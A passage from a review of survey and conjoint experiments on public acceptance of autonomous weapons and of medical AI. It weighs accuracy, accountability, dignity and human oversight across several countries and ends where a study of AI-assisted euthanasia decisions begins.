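The size of this part can be estimated in two ways. In the survey of 300, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone were 1.036 times as high for each percentage point that a person's estimates shifted in its favour. At that rate, closing the average gap of 18 points would multiply the odds by about 1.9 (1.036^18). The equal-risk information in the main experiment multiplied them by a similar factor, 2.0. The agreement is encouraging, but the first figure is only a correlation, and people who dislike autonomous weapons may give high estimates of their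 risk because they dislike them.

On either estimate, correcting the belief alone has a small effect. If people cared only about the risk to civilians, about half of those who read that the risk was equal should have chosen each drone, but only 14 per cent chose the autonomous one. In the survey of 300, people who thought the risks were roughly equal also tended to choose the pilot.

Some of the remaining opposition may come from respondents who remembered that the story gave the same risk for both drones but still suspected that a computer would do worse in a real village. Others may have believed the figures but expected the autonomous drone to fail in other ways, such as missing the insurgents. In a further survey of 1,037 people, those who expected the autonomous drone to be better at accomplishing the mission were more likely to choose it, as were those who expected it to make fewer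 misidentifications. A third group objected to a machine deciding to kill, however accurate it was.

Why a modest difference in the stated risk had such a large effect is harder to explain. Going by the survey of 300, people's estimates would have to shift by about 66 percentage points to multiply the odds by ten. Guesses are noisy, which makes their link with choices look weaker than it is, and respondents probably trusted data from previous operations more than their own estimates. The comparison also gave them a simple reason to choose the autonomous drone, because choosing the pilot now meant accepting a greater risk to civilians.

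The belief that autonomous weapons make more mistakes may be correct. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, reports that autonomous weapons already used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan are unreliable at telling fighters from civilians in cities. This finding is not a comparison with human pilots, who also make mistakes, but it means that the safer autonomous drone in one version of the story may not exist yet. Rosendorf and colleagues predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if they eventually prove better at telling targets from civilians, but add that there is no guarantee the weapons will do so.

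### Naming accountable officers

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible when one kills civilians, because the commander did not choose the target and the machine cannot be punished. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, 53 per cent of opponents agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. If this belief causes opposition, naming someone who will answer for mistakes should reduce that opposition.

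One version told respondents that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk of misidentification and would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. Of these respondents, 16 per cent chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14 per cent of those who read only that the risks were equal, and the difference was not significant. With about 200 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true increase to around 25 per cent, but the researchers repeated the comparison in the survey of 1,037 people and again found no effect.

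Rosendorf and colleagues caution that this does not make responsibility irrelevant to the public. In the larger survey, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55 per cent thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. Reading about the officers did not significantly change either view. The experiment tested whether one sentence of reassurance would change people's choices, but the sentence does not seem to have reassured them. It also applied to the whole strike, so it may have suggested that someone would be equally accountable whichever drone was used.

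Other results do suggest that accountability had little influence on this choice. People who thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for the autonomous drone's mistakes were neither more nor less likely to choose it. When people in the control group explained their choice in their own words, only 8 of 216 mentioned responsibility, although many people agree with the accountability objection when a pollster raises it.

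### Concern about dignity

Another common objection is that killing people by algorithm violates their dignity because it treats them as data points. Rosendorf and colleagues could not randomly vary this supposed violation, since it is the same in every version of the story. Instead, they surveyed 836 of the original 999 respondents again a month later and measured how much each one cared about dignity.

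Respondents rated their agreement with three statements: that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and that a proposed machine for executing prisoners would violate their dignity more seriously than existing methods. The researchers averaged each person's ratings, and people with higher averages were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.

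Rosendorf and colleagues describe this as very limited evidence. The link disappeared when they weighted the sample to match the population, and it was not significant among people who had read that the piloted drone was riskier. The measure is also questionable, because someone who agrees that only humans should kill humans has almost said that they oppose autonomous weapons. A link between that answer and the choice of drone therefore reveals little about dignity.

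In the survey of 1,037 people, the researchers asked directly about dignity, and 71 per cent saw no difference between being killed by the piloted drone and being killed by the one run by a computer program. Yet 41 per cent thought that being killed by the program was less ethical, and these people were more likely to choose the pilot. Some respondents evidently had a moral objection that they did not see as being about dignity. A few wrote that a human should do the killing, or that a computer would not care who its target was.

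### Results from other countries

All of this evidence comes from Americans judging a strike on insurgents. Approval might be unusually high when the target is a terrorist group, and people in other countries might care less about error rates. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, joined by Anja Dahlmann, tested both possibilities in *Mind over Metal* (2026), an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

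According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had a similar effect on support in all four countries, although respondents in China were more supportive overall. The type of enemy had no significant effect. The higher support in China does not seem to reflect a general willingness to let machines make life-and-death decisions, since Dong and colleagues' Chinese respondents rated a driving system far below a human driver before they learned the outcome.

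A Japanese survey found much higher support than the American experiments, but it asked a different question. In *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, Arai and Matsumoto (2023) asked respondents to imagine leading Country A, which is fighting in a city in Country B. Sending soldiers would cause 10 casualties among their own combatants, 100 among enemy combatants and 100 among enemy civilians. Using autonomous weapons would cause no casualties on their own side and 100 in total on the other. Of the 445 people whose answers passed the quality checks, 49 per cent would use the weapons, 24 per cent would not, and 27 per cent found it difficult to decide.

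The alternative here was a ground battle with more than twice as many casualties. The result is therefore better compared with the American versions in which the autonomous drone was safer than with the control version, where 7 per cent chose it. Given the large difference in casualties, the 24 per cent who refused are more striking than the 49 per cent who agreed.

Each respondent also considered a remotely controlled weapon in place of the autonomous one, and 57 per cent would use it. Arai and Matsumoto report that the 8-point difference between the two weapons was not significant. That is surprising for a sample of 445. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 75 times, even under a standard test that treats the answers as coming from two separate groups. Some preference for human control probably exists in Japan too, though it looks much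 weaker than in the American control group. Respondents did not have to choose between the two weapons, so someone who mildly preferred the remote one could accept both. When the scenario replaced Country A with Japan defending itself, 58 per cent would use the autonomous weapon.

Beliefs about civilian casualties again correlated closely with the decision. Among people who thought autonomous weapons would reduce casualties, 78 per cent would use the weapons, compared with 41 per cent of those who expected an increase and 24 per cent of those who could not say. Arai and Matsumoto did not vary the casualty figures, so some respondents may have decided first and adjusted their expectations to fit.

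In Arai and Matsumoto's story, using autonomous weapons would cause 100 casualties in Country B, combatants and civilians together. Civilian casualties therefore could not exceed the 100 that would result from sending soldiers, yet 37 per cent of respondents said the weapons would increase them. These respondents had passed checks on their understanding of the survey, and the researchers had already discarded 755 of 1,200 responses. They may have misread the total or disbelieved it. Either would weaken the effect of any error rate given in a story, and may help explain why so few Americans chose the autonomous drone when told the risks were equal.

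The Japanese respondents also gave different reasons from the Americans. Of the 107 who would not use autonomous weapons, 51 said it was against human dignity for machines to kill and injure people, 31 said machines cannot be held responsible for mistakes, and only 13 mentioned technical failure. Among the Americans, concern about mistakes dominated and hardly anyone mentioned responsibility. The two countries may differ, but the studies also asked for reasons in different ways. Arai and Matsumoto had people pick a reason from a list, while the Americans wrote their own. The Japanese scenario also fixed the number of casualties in advance, which gave respondents less reason to worry about malfunctions.

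## Lethal force: human control and objections of principle

Many Americans who preferred the piloted drone changed their choice once the autonomous one put fewer civilians at risk. Their objection was contingent, meaning it depended on a fact about the weapon that could change. Someone who thinks only a human should decide to kill another human has a non-contingent objection, which would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake.

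The difference matters for a legal argument against the weapons. Carpenter writes in Duck of Minerva that the campaigning report *Losing Humanity* cited the Martens Clause, a passage in the Hague Convention that encourages states to consider the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific law applies. If the public objects only because it expects mistakes, this argument will weaken as the weapons improve.

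In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Horowitz divided the ethical debate over autonomous weapons into three questions: whether the weapons can work effectively, whether humans can be accountable for them, and whether leaving life-and-death decisions to machines inherently undermines human dignity. Better technology could answer an objection about effectiveness but not one about dignity. Accountability is harder to classify, because a government could decide by law who answers for a strike, but that would not satisfy critics who think it unfair to punish whoever the law names.

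People's own explanations are often just as hard to classify. Good Authority reports that "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians" were among the four most common themes in opponents' written comments, and that many opponents insisted on keeping a human in the loop. One of them justified this apparent principle with a claim about ability: "the problems that arise require human reasoning". A machine that reasoned well enough would overcome that objection.

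### Moral conviction and concern with outcomes

Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes to autonomous weapons depends on moral conviction (the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong) and on whether people are concerned with the weapons' inherent characteristics or with their outcomes. Combining these two factors gives four categories.

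In a 2020 working paper with the same title, Horowitz and Maxey called their four types moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology sceptics. Going by the names, the moral instinct group thinks it wrong for a machine to kill, whatever the result. The moral outcome group thinks it wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians, and for the same reason might think it wrong to refuse one that kills fewer. The operational outcome group cares whether the weapon wins battles, and the sceptics distrust the technology without seeing a moral issue in it.

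Horowitz and Maxey tested the categories with two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, but opponents' reasoning varied and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A strong moral objection can therefore still depend on outcomes, so a poll in which most people call the weapons immoral does not show how many would object to a perfectly accurate one.

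A better test is to hold the outcomes constant and see whether the type of weapon still matters. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment of this kind with an American sample. The experiment varied a military strike's expected civilian casualties, its effectiveness and the weapon used. Casualties had the largest effect on support, but when the other features were the same, people consistently preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, and then chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. People evidently object to some weapons for reasons beyond the expected casualties, although none of the six types was an autonomous weapon.

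The drone experiment gives only a rough indication of how many people object in principle to autonomous weapons. About a third of respondents kept the human pilot even when that meant a much higher risk to civilians, so at most about a third had an objection of principle strong enough to outweigh that risk. Others may have had a weaker objection, which they set aside to save civilians but which would still count against a perfectly accurate weapon.

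### Six military uses in nine countries

Most surveys on this subject ask only about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked about a wider range of military AI. Early in 2026, they surveyed 9,000 people online, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses of it were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

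In three uses that do not involve lethal force, AI analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommends safe evacuation routes, or controls drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes, suggests attack options during combat, or runs a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The researchers arranged each set in order of increasing automation.

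| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Autonomous defence system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
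| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The autonomous defence system scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. It scored between 0.22 points (Taiwan) and 0.65 points (Germany) lower than the system that suggests attack options. These differences are modest on a seven-point scale, which fits the idea that many people who chose the piloted drone only slightly preferred it.

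This was not an experiment. Every respondent rated all six uses, and the uses differ in much more than lethality and automation. For example, evacuation routes save lives, while supply routes are targets. The autonomous system probably rated higher because it is defensive, and lower because its description, unlike the others, rules out human intervention. To isolate the effect of human control, researchers would need to describe the same defence system to everyone and randomly vary whether an officer must approve each attack.

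The averages also leave out people who gave no rating. In France, only 674 of the 1,000 respondents rated the autonomous system. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to rate none of the six uses, so the table may slightly overstate acceptance.

Jungherr and colleagues also estimated how respondents' other attitudes related to their average rating of the six uses. Each figure below is the difference in that rating, in points, between people one standard deviation apart on one attitude, with the other attitudes held constant.

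| Attitude | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| Seeing AI as beneficial to society | +0.63 |
| Favouring the use of military force | +0.23 |
| Seeing AI as risky for society | +0.13 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.13 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.03 |

The researchers measured principled opposition with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no relationship with overall support for the six uses. That is understandable, since someone who opposes autonomous killing has no obvious reason to oppose a program that reads satellite images. For the autonomous defence system alone, the relationship was −0.17. Seeing AI as beneficial was much more strongly related to support for that system (+0.74).

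That link is oddly weak. In Spain, average agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable was 5.71 out of 7, yet the autonomous defence system scored 4.87 for appropriateness. Some people may have considered a defensive system different, or pictured the "enemy units" as vehicles.

Another possibility is that some respondents give high ratings to almost anything. In Taiwan, respondents on average agreed both that military force is never justified (5.48) and that Taiwan should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31). A habit of giving high ratings would hide part of any negative link between moral opposition and support. It could also help explain why people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, a result that surprised Jungherr and colleagues. They suggest instead that these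 people may want their own country to have a powerful technology that its rivals will have too, or may regard AI as important. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right.

### Military officers

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment in October 2023 to test what affects senior military officers' trust in AI. The officers were studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and most were aged 36 to 55. They imagined a large war against an equally powerful enemy in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology.

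Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko varied nine features:

- whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of soldiers it saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
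- which other country had adopted it

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. Trust fell by 0.12 when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes.

Because the experiment randomized precision and casualties separately from autonomy, a belief that fully autonomous systems are less precise or kill more civilians can't explain the officers' lower trust in them. The officers could still have expected other kinds of failure. Lushenko defines trust as an expectation that the technology will perform reliably, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that an officer thought the system was morally wrong.

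Other features mattered as much or more. International regulation raised trust by about as much as full autonomy lowered it, and going from the lowest level of precision to the highest raised it slightly more, by 0.11. The highest number of civilian casualties lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The officers' written comments include both kinds of objection. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable, a condition engineers could meet. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

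American officers and the American public seem fairly similar on this point. Americans in Jungherr and colleagues' survey rated the autonomous defence system 0.52 points lower than the system that suggests attack options, a gap that is also about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match is partly luck, since the officers rated trust and the public rated appropriateness, for different systems. But the similarity fits Carpenter's 2013 survey, in which most military personnel, like most of the public, opposed autonomous weapons.

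### When a rival builds the weapons

The officers' trust did not depend on whether an ally, a partner or an adversary had also adopted the technology. This is reasonable if trust means expecting a system to work, because the American system does not become more reliable when China has a similar one. One officer even thought China might have developed ways to counter it.

Rivalry seems to matter more when the question is whether to build the weapons. In a poll of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025 by Gallup and the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project, 48 per cent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, published that September, support rose to 53 per cent, and strong support from 12 to 25 per cent, when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing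 such weapons.

The figures do not show that many opponents changed their minds, although the headline suggests that they did. At first, 13 per cent of respondents neither supported nor opposed the weapons. If all of them had become supporters, support would have reached 52 per cent, almost the reported total. Some opponents probably did change sides, but possibly very few. The term "AI-enabled weapons" is also broad and could include weapons whose targets a human chooses.

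DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested the effect of competition in *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The researchers conclude that concern for security can override opposition to the weapons. That explains the effect of rivals better than the effect of allies, whose weapons pose little threat. People may also take development by other countries as a sign that the weapons work or are becoming normal, much as Kramer and colleagues' respondents viewed computers more favorably when they already ran kidney exchanges.

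In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied how people respond when a rival automates the launch of its nuclear weapons. In their experiments, about 1,860 members of the British public and 117 members of Parliament imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked its forces. Humans controlled the launch in one version, and an AI system would launch automatically in the other. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and whether Britain should defy it, but not whether people approved of automated launch systems or wanted Britain to have one.

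These experiments therefore do not measure acceptance, but they provide evidence about one contingent objection, the risk of accidents. In the first public sample, people put the risk of an accidental launch about 13 percentage points higher when the system was automated. Among the members of Parliament, the difference was not significant. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may reduce public support for adopting such systems, but they did not test this. The public was not significantly more supportive of military spending when the threat was automated than when it was under human control.

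Even if some people drop their opposition once a rival builds the weapons, they may still object on principle, because a principle can be outweighed without being abandoned. Many people think killing is wrong and still accept it in self-defence. A rival's weapons may likewise give people a strong reason to accept something they still think is bad.

People who have abandoned their objection to the weapons should lose interest in restricting them, while people who still object but think the objection is outweighed should prefer that nobody has them. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that competition from other countries raised support for the weapons but did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This fits the second prediction, since a person can reasonably favour a disarmament treaty and still oppose disarming alone.

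The result does not prove that people object on principle, because they might want global limits only to prevent accidents. The reply also doesn't help anyone whose principle allows no exceptions. In seven of the nine countries Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, average agreement that machines should "never" make life-and-death decisions without human control was above 6 out of 7. Anyone who means this literally can't make an exception for a rival's weapons. They could still consistently have supported development in the Gallup poll if they wanted their country to have the weapons as a deterrent and never to use them without human control.

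## Medicine: how patients weigh accuracy against a doctor's presence

Medical researchers usually ask respondents to imagine being the patient, whereas people who judge a drone strike are considering what may happen to strangers. The patient would suffer from the machine's mistakes and might miss having a doctor in the room. Some researchers vary the machine's accuracy and the doctor's role independently, so they can estimate how much accuracy people would give up to keep a doctor.

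### Six features of a visit about a rash

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 3,000 American adults, run at the end of 2024. Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a nearby medical facility photographed the rash and an AI model gave an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. Every visit used AI and cost the same.

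The visits differed in six features. The table gives their effects on respondents' choices, in percentage points.

| Feature | Level | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance | Better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI performance | About the same as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI performance | About the same as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
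| Clinician present | Yes | No | +18.4 |
| Training data | Representative of the US population | No information | +11.9 |
| Training data | Disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information | Not significant |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration | Yes | No | +11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious medical centre | Yes | No | +11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Yes | No | +7.8 |

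The trust ratings followed almost the same pattern. Respondents reacted no worse to skewed training data than to being told nothing about the data. They may have assumed that undisclosed data would be skewed anyway, or they may have liked the word "representative" without minding its opposite.

Among the AI systems a clinic might realistically use, a clinician's presence matters more than accuracy. The clinician's presence makes a difference of 18.4 points, compared with 13.4 points between an AI that matches a general practitioner and one that beats a specialist. Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, a University of Michigan article about the study, reports that accuracy outweighed every other feature. That is true over the full range, from an AI worse than a general practitioner to one better than a specialist, but few clinics would knowingly use an AI that is worse than a general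 practitioner.

### An accurate AI alone or a weaker one with a doctor

Bracic and colleagues caution that their averages say nothing about particular combinations of features. A rough estimate is still possible with three assumptions:

- The two visits are the same in all other features.
- A clinician adds 18.4 points whatever the AI's performance.
- The share of people choosing a visit is 50 per cent plus the difference between the two visits' total points.

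An AI that beats specialists, with no clinician, then has 32.5 points. An AI on a par with a general practitioner, with a clinician, has 19.1 + 18.4 = 37.5. The difference is 5 points, so 45 per cent would choose the more accurate AI alone and 55 per cent the less accurate AI with a clinician. The next table gives the estimated share choosing the AI alone in each comparison where it is more accurate.

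| AI alone | Against an AI worse than a general practitioner, with a clinician | Against an AI equal to a general practitioner, with a clinician | Against an AI equal to a specialist, with a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than a specialist | 64% | 45% | 39% |
| Equal to a specialist | 56% | 37% | – |
| Equal to a general practitioner | 51% | – | – |

On these figures, people would accept an AI that only matches a general practitioner over one that outperforms specialists if it meant having a clinician present, but they would not accept an AI that is worse than a general practitioner.

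The second assumption is the most doubtful, because a clinician probably matters more when the AI is poor. Suppose a clinician adds 35 points when the AI is worse than a general practitioner and 13 points at each of the other three levels. The average is still about 18 points, so the published effects would look the same. But the AI that beats specialists would narrowly win the contest it lost 45 to 55.

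Respondents also had to guess what the clinician would do. If they assumed that the clinician would catch the AI's mistakes, a visit with a weak AI and a clinician may have seemed as accurate as an ordinary appointment, so they would have given up little or no accuracy by choosing it. To find out how much accuracy people would give up, researchers would need to state the accuracy of the whole visit, with and without the clinician.

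*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* tested this trade-off more directly. Participants in a consultation about consent to surgery compared an AI alone with a human doctor who gave much worse information, and they preferred the doctor. This result should be treated with some caution because the paper's text and a figure caption label the two options in opposite ways. People may also value human contact more when having an operation explained than when having a rash diagnosed.

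### A heart monitor and a German hospital

Two other experiments varied both performance and oversight. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu (2026) showed 340 American patients pairs of labels for a smartwatch and phone app that detects an irregular heartbeat. For each pair, the patients said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

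People were 15.5 percentage points more likely to trust a device, and 17.9 points more likely to use it, when told that the patient's own healthcare provider had verified the results. High performance, compared with low, raised trust by 16.6 points and use by 14.9, while information about regulatory approval raised trust by 19.3 points and use by 13.3. Approval therefore had the largest effect on trust and the provider's verification had the largest effect on use, although the differences are small for a sample of this size. Verification raised the chance of use by 30 points among people aged 55 or over, compared with 13 to 14 points among younger people.

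Respondents also rated four labels one at a time, and information about performance, oversight, approval and the AI's added value still improved their opinions of the device. Performance made no significant difference when Bigman and Gray's respondents judged a single decider, but Zhu's respondents could compare each label with those they had already seen.

In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025), Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues gave 3,030 people in Germany two short descriptions of AI in a city hospital, one about diagnosis and one about planning treatment. The researchers varied whether the AI or the doctors made the decisions, how often the AI was wrong compared with doctors, how it affected costs, and whether doctors could trace and monitor its work. Respondents rated their support on a seven-point scale.

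For diagnosis, support was 0.70 points higher when the AI made fewer mistakes than doctors, and 0.78 points lower when it made more, compared with when it made equally many. Support was 0.41 points lower when the AI decided independently than when doctors decided with its help. Adding these effects suggests that Germans would prefer an independent AI that makes fewer mistakes than doctors to one that makes equally many but only helps doctors decide, by 0.29 points. This seems to contradict the American estimate, in which respondents preferred a less accurate AI with a clinician to a more accurate AI without one.

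The contradiction depends partly on what counts as oversight. In the German experiment, an AI could decide independently while doctors still monitored it constantly. If the AI was neither traceable nor monitored, its rating fell a further 0.86 points. If human involvement includes both the decision and the monitoring, removing it lowers the rating by 1.27 points, far more than the 0.70 gained from fewer mistakes.

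In all three experiments, people wanted both good performance and human oversight. Which mattered more depended on how far apart the researchers set the levels of performance and how they divided oversight into features, so the results don't show which matters more in general. Kühne and colleagues also describe a Danish conjoint experiment by Ploug and co-authors, in which about 1,000 people chose between hospitals that used AI. The researchers varied accuracy too, but the most important feature was that doctors were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment planning.

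### Adding AI to a doctor

None of these experiments included a doctor working without AI. They measure how much adding a doctor makes an AI more appealing, but adding AI to a doctor's work may have a different effect. TechTarget's *Physician AI use damages patient trust, perceived competence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 American adults considered doctors who used AI less competent and less trustworthy. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found a bias against advice labelled as coming from AI, even when a doctor had supervised it.

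Knowing who wrote medical advice can matter more to people than the quality of the advice. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,455 people to rate replies to patients' messages. Participants preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but they were less satisfied with an AI's reply than a human's when they were told who had written it.

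*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, found that most patients in the relevant studies preferred a doctor supported by AI to a doctor or AI alone. In one of those studies, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening. People may rate a doctor lower for using AI when they judge only that doctor, but still choose the combination when they see all the options together.

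### The worry about being an exception

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) had earlier run ten experiments on why people resist medical AI. They attributed the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine is less able than a human to account for what is unusual about a patient. Someone with this belief can accept that a program is right for 90 patients in 100 and still expect to be one of the other ten. In the experiments, the resistance disappeared when the AI's care was presented as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

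In most of the ten experiments, the human and the AI were equally accurate or respondents could not compare them. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three experiments in which the AI was sometimes better. Respondents compared two providers for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or a pacemaker operation, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. They preferred the AI when it was better, with averages between 4.64 and 5.25 when it was slightly better than the human and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much better. This preference was weaker than their preference for a better human over a worse one.

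Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They argued that people weigh their dislike of an automated provider against other features, such as cost and performance. The two sides therefore agree on the main point, and conjoint experiments like the one about the rash now estimate how much each feature matters to people.

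A later experiment, from early 2021, gives mixed support to the idea of uniqueness neglect. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 Americans to imagine they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, and to choose between a human specialist and a clinic where AI did all the analysis. When responses were weighted to match the US population, 52.9 per cent chose the specialist and 47.1 per cent the AI. Whether the illness was life-threatening made no significant difference.

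Telling respondents that the AI was more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, or roughly ten percentage points when about half of people choose each option. Two other statements were closer to the worry about uniqueness:

- In one, the AI used 36 measurements to produce a treatment plan "just for you". This had no significant effect.
- In the other, a trained counsellor at the AI clinic spent 45 minutes listening to the patient's values and goals. This multiplied the odds by 1.27.

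If people mainly feared that the AI would overlook their characteristics, the 36 measurements should have helped. The counsellor may have helped because patients want someone to listen to them, whether or not this improves the diagnosis. However, the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Robertson and colleagues were surprised that respondents did not choose the AI more often when their own doctor promised to explain its results and incorporate them into a final opinion. But the doctor made the same promise about the specialist's results, so the promise gave respondents no particular reason to prefer the AI. The sentence about accountable officers in the drone experiment had a similar weakness.

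*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) measured uniqueness neglect when a doctor makes the final decision. In the first of two German experiments, 489 people imagined visits to an eye doctor who used no AI, an AI that highlighted features in an image, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis. They rated from 1 to 7 how much the provider would overlook their unique circumstances. The averages were 2.96 without AI, 2.93 with highlighting alone, and 3.24 with a suggested diagnosis. The increase with a suggested diagnosis was small, and it was no longer significant when the analysis included people who had misremembered the AI's role.

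The second experiment, with 570 people, provides better evidence. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, uniqueness neglect was 0.67 points higher for an AI that suggested a diagnosis than for one that only highlighted features. When the doctor formed an opinion before seeing the AI's output, the difference was about 0.18 points and not statistically significant. Many respondents commented that they worried doctors would rely too heavily on the AI, which may explain these results. If so, patients do not need the AI to understand what is special about them, as long as a doctor has considered their case independently. Most respondents were in their twenties, and older patients may react differently.

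Ratings of personal attention may also reflect a general opinion of the AI. In Kühne and colleagues' experiment, people rated a personalised diagnosis 0.35 points less likely when the AI decided independently. But they also rated it 0.74 points less likely when the AI made more mistakes than doctors, though an error rate has no obvious connection with attention to the individual.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand, and partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. Patients who learned how little they knew about a doctor's reasoning might object less to an algorithm.

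### Technical trust and moral decisions

Most of these experiments test whether people trust a machine to get the right answer. Whether a rash is psoriasis has a correct answer, and nobody has to decide whose interests come first. The same is true of diagnosing leukaemia, though the consequences are far more serious. Uniqueness neglect is also a belief about performance, since it is the worry that a machine's average accuracy may not apply to oneself. In the debate over autonomous weapons, this would be called a contingent objection, meaning one that could be resolved with better evidence.

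Some patients have objections that no accuracy figure would answer. Before their experiment, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 24 patients, some of whom suggested that God would work through human doctors. In the experiment, people who considered religion important had about a third lower odds of choosing the AI, although this correlation does not explain why.

Allocating scarce treatment involves a conflict of values even when every diagnosis is correct. Public approval matters in practice because it may affect how many people donate organs, as *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* points out. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, compared views of AI in diagnosis and in allocating medical resources. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *AI in health*, people were less concerned about AI allocating resources, such as specialist appointments, because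 they saw it as impartial. Ignoring what is special about each patient may seem careless in diagnosis but fair when allocating appointments. However, people were less concerned only if the patient got the appointment, so some may have been judging the result more than the procedure.

The most thorough study of a value-laden medical choice is *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025), which reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man called Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human doctor or an AI concludes that he will probably never regain consciousness and either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Respondents rated their moral approval of the decision from 1 to 7.

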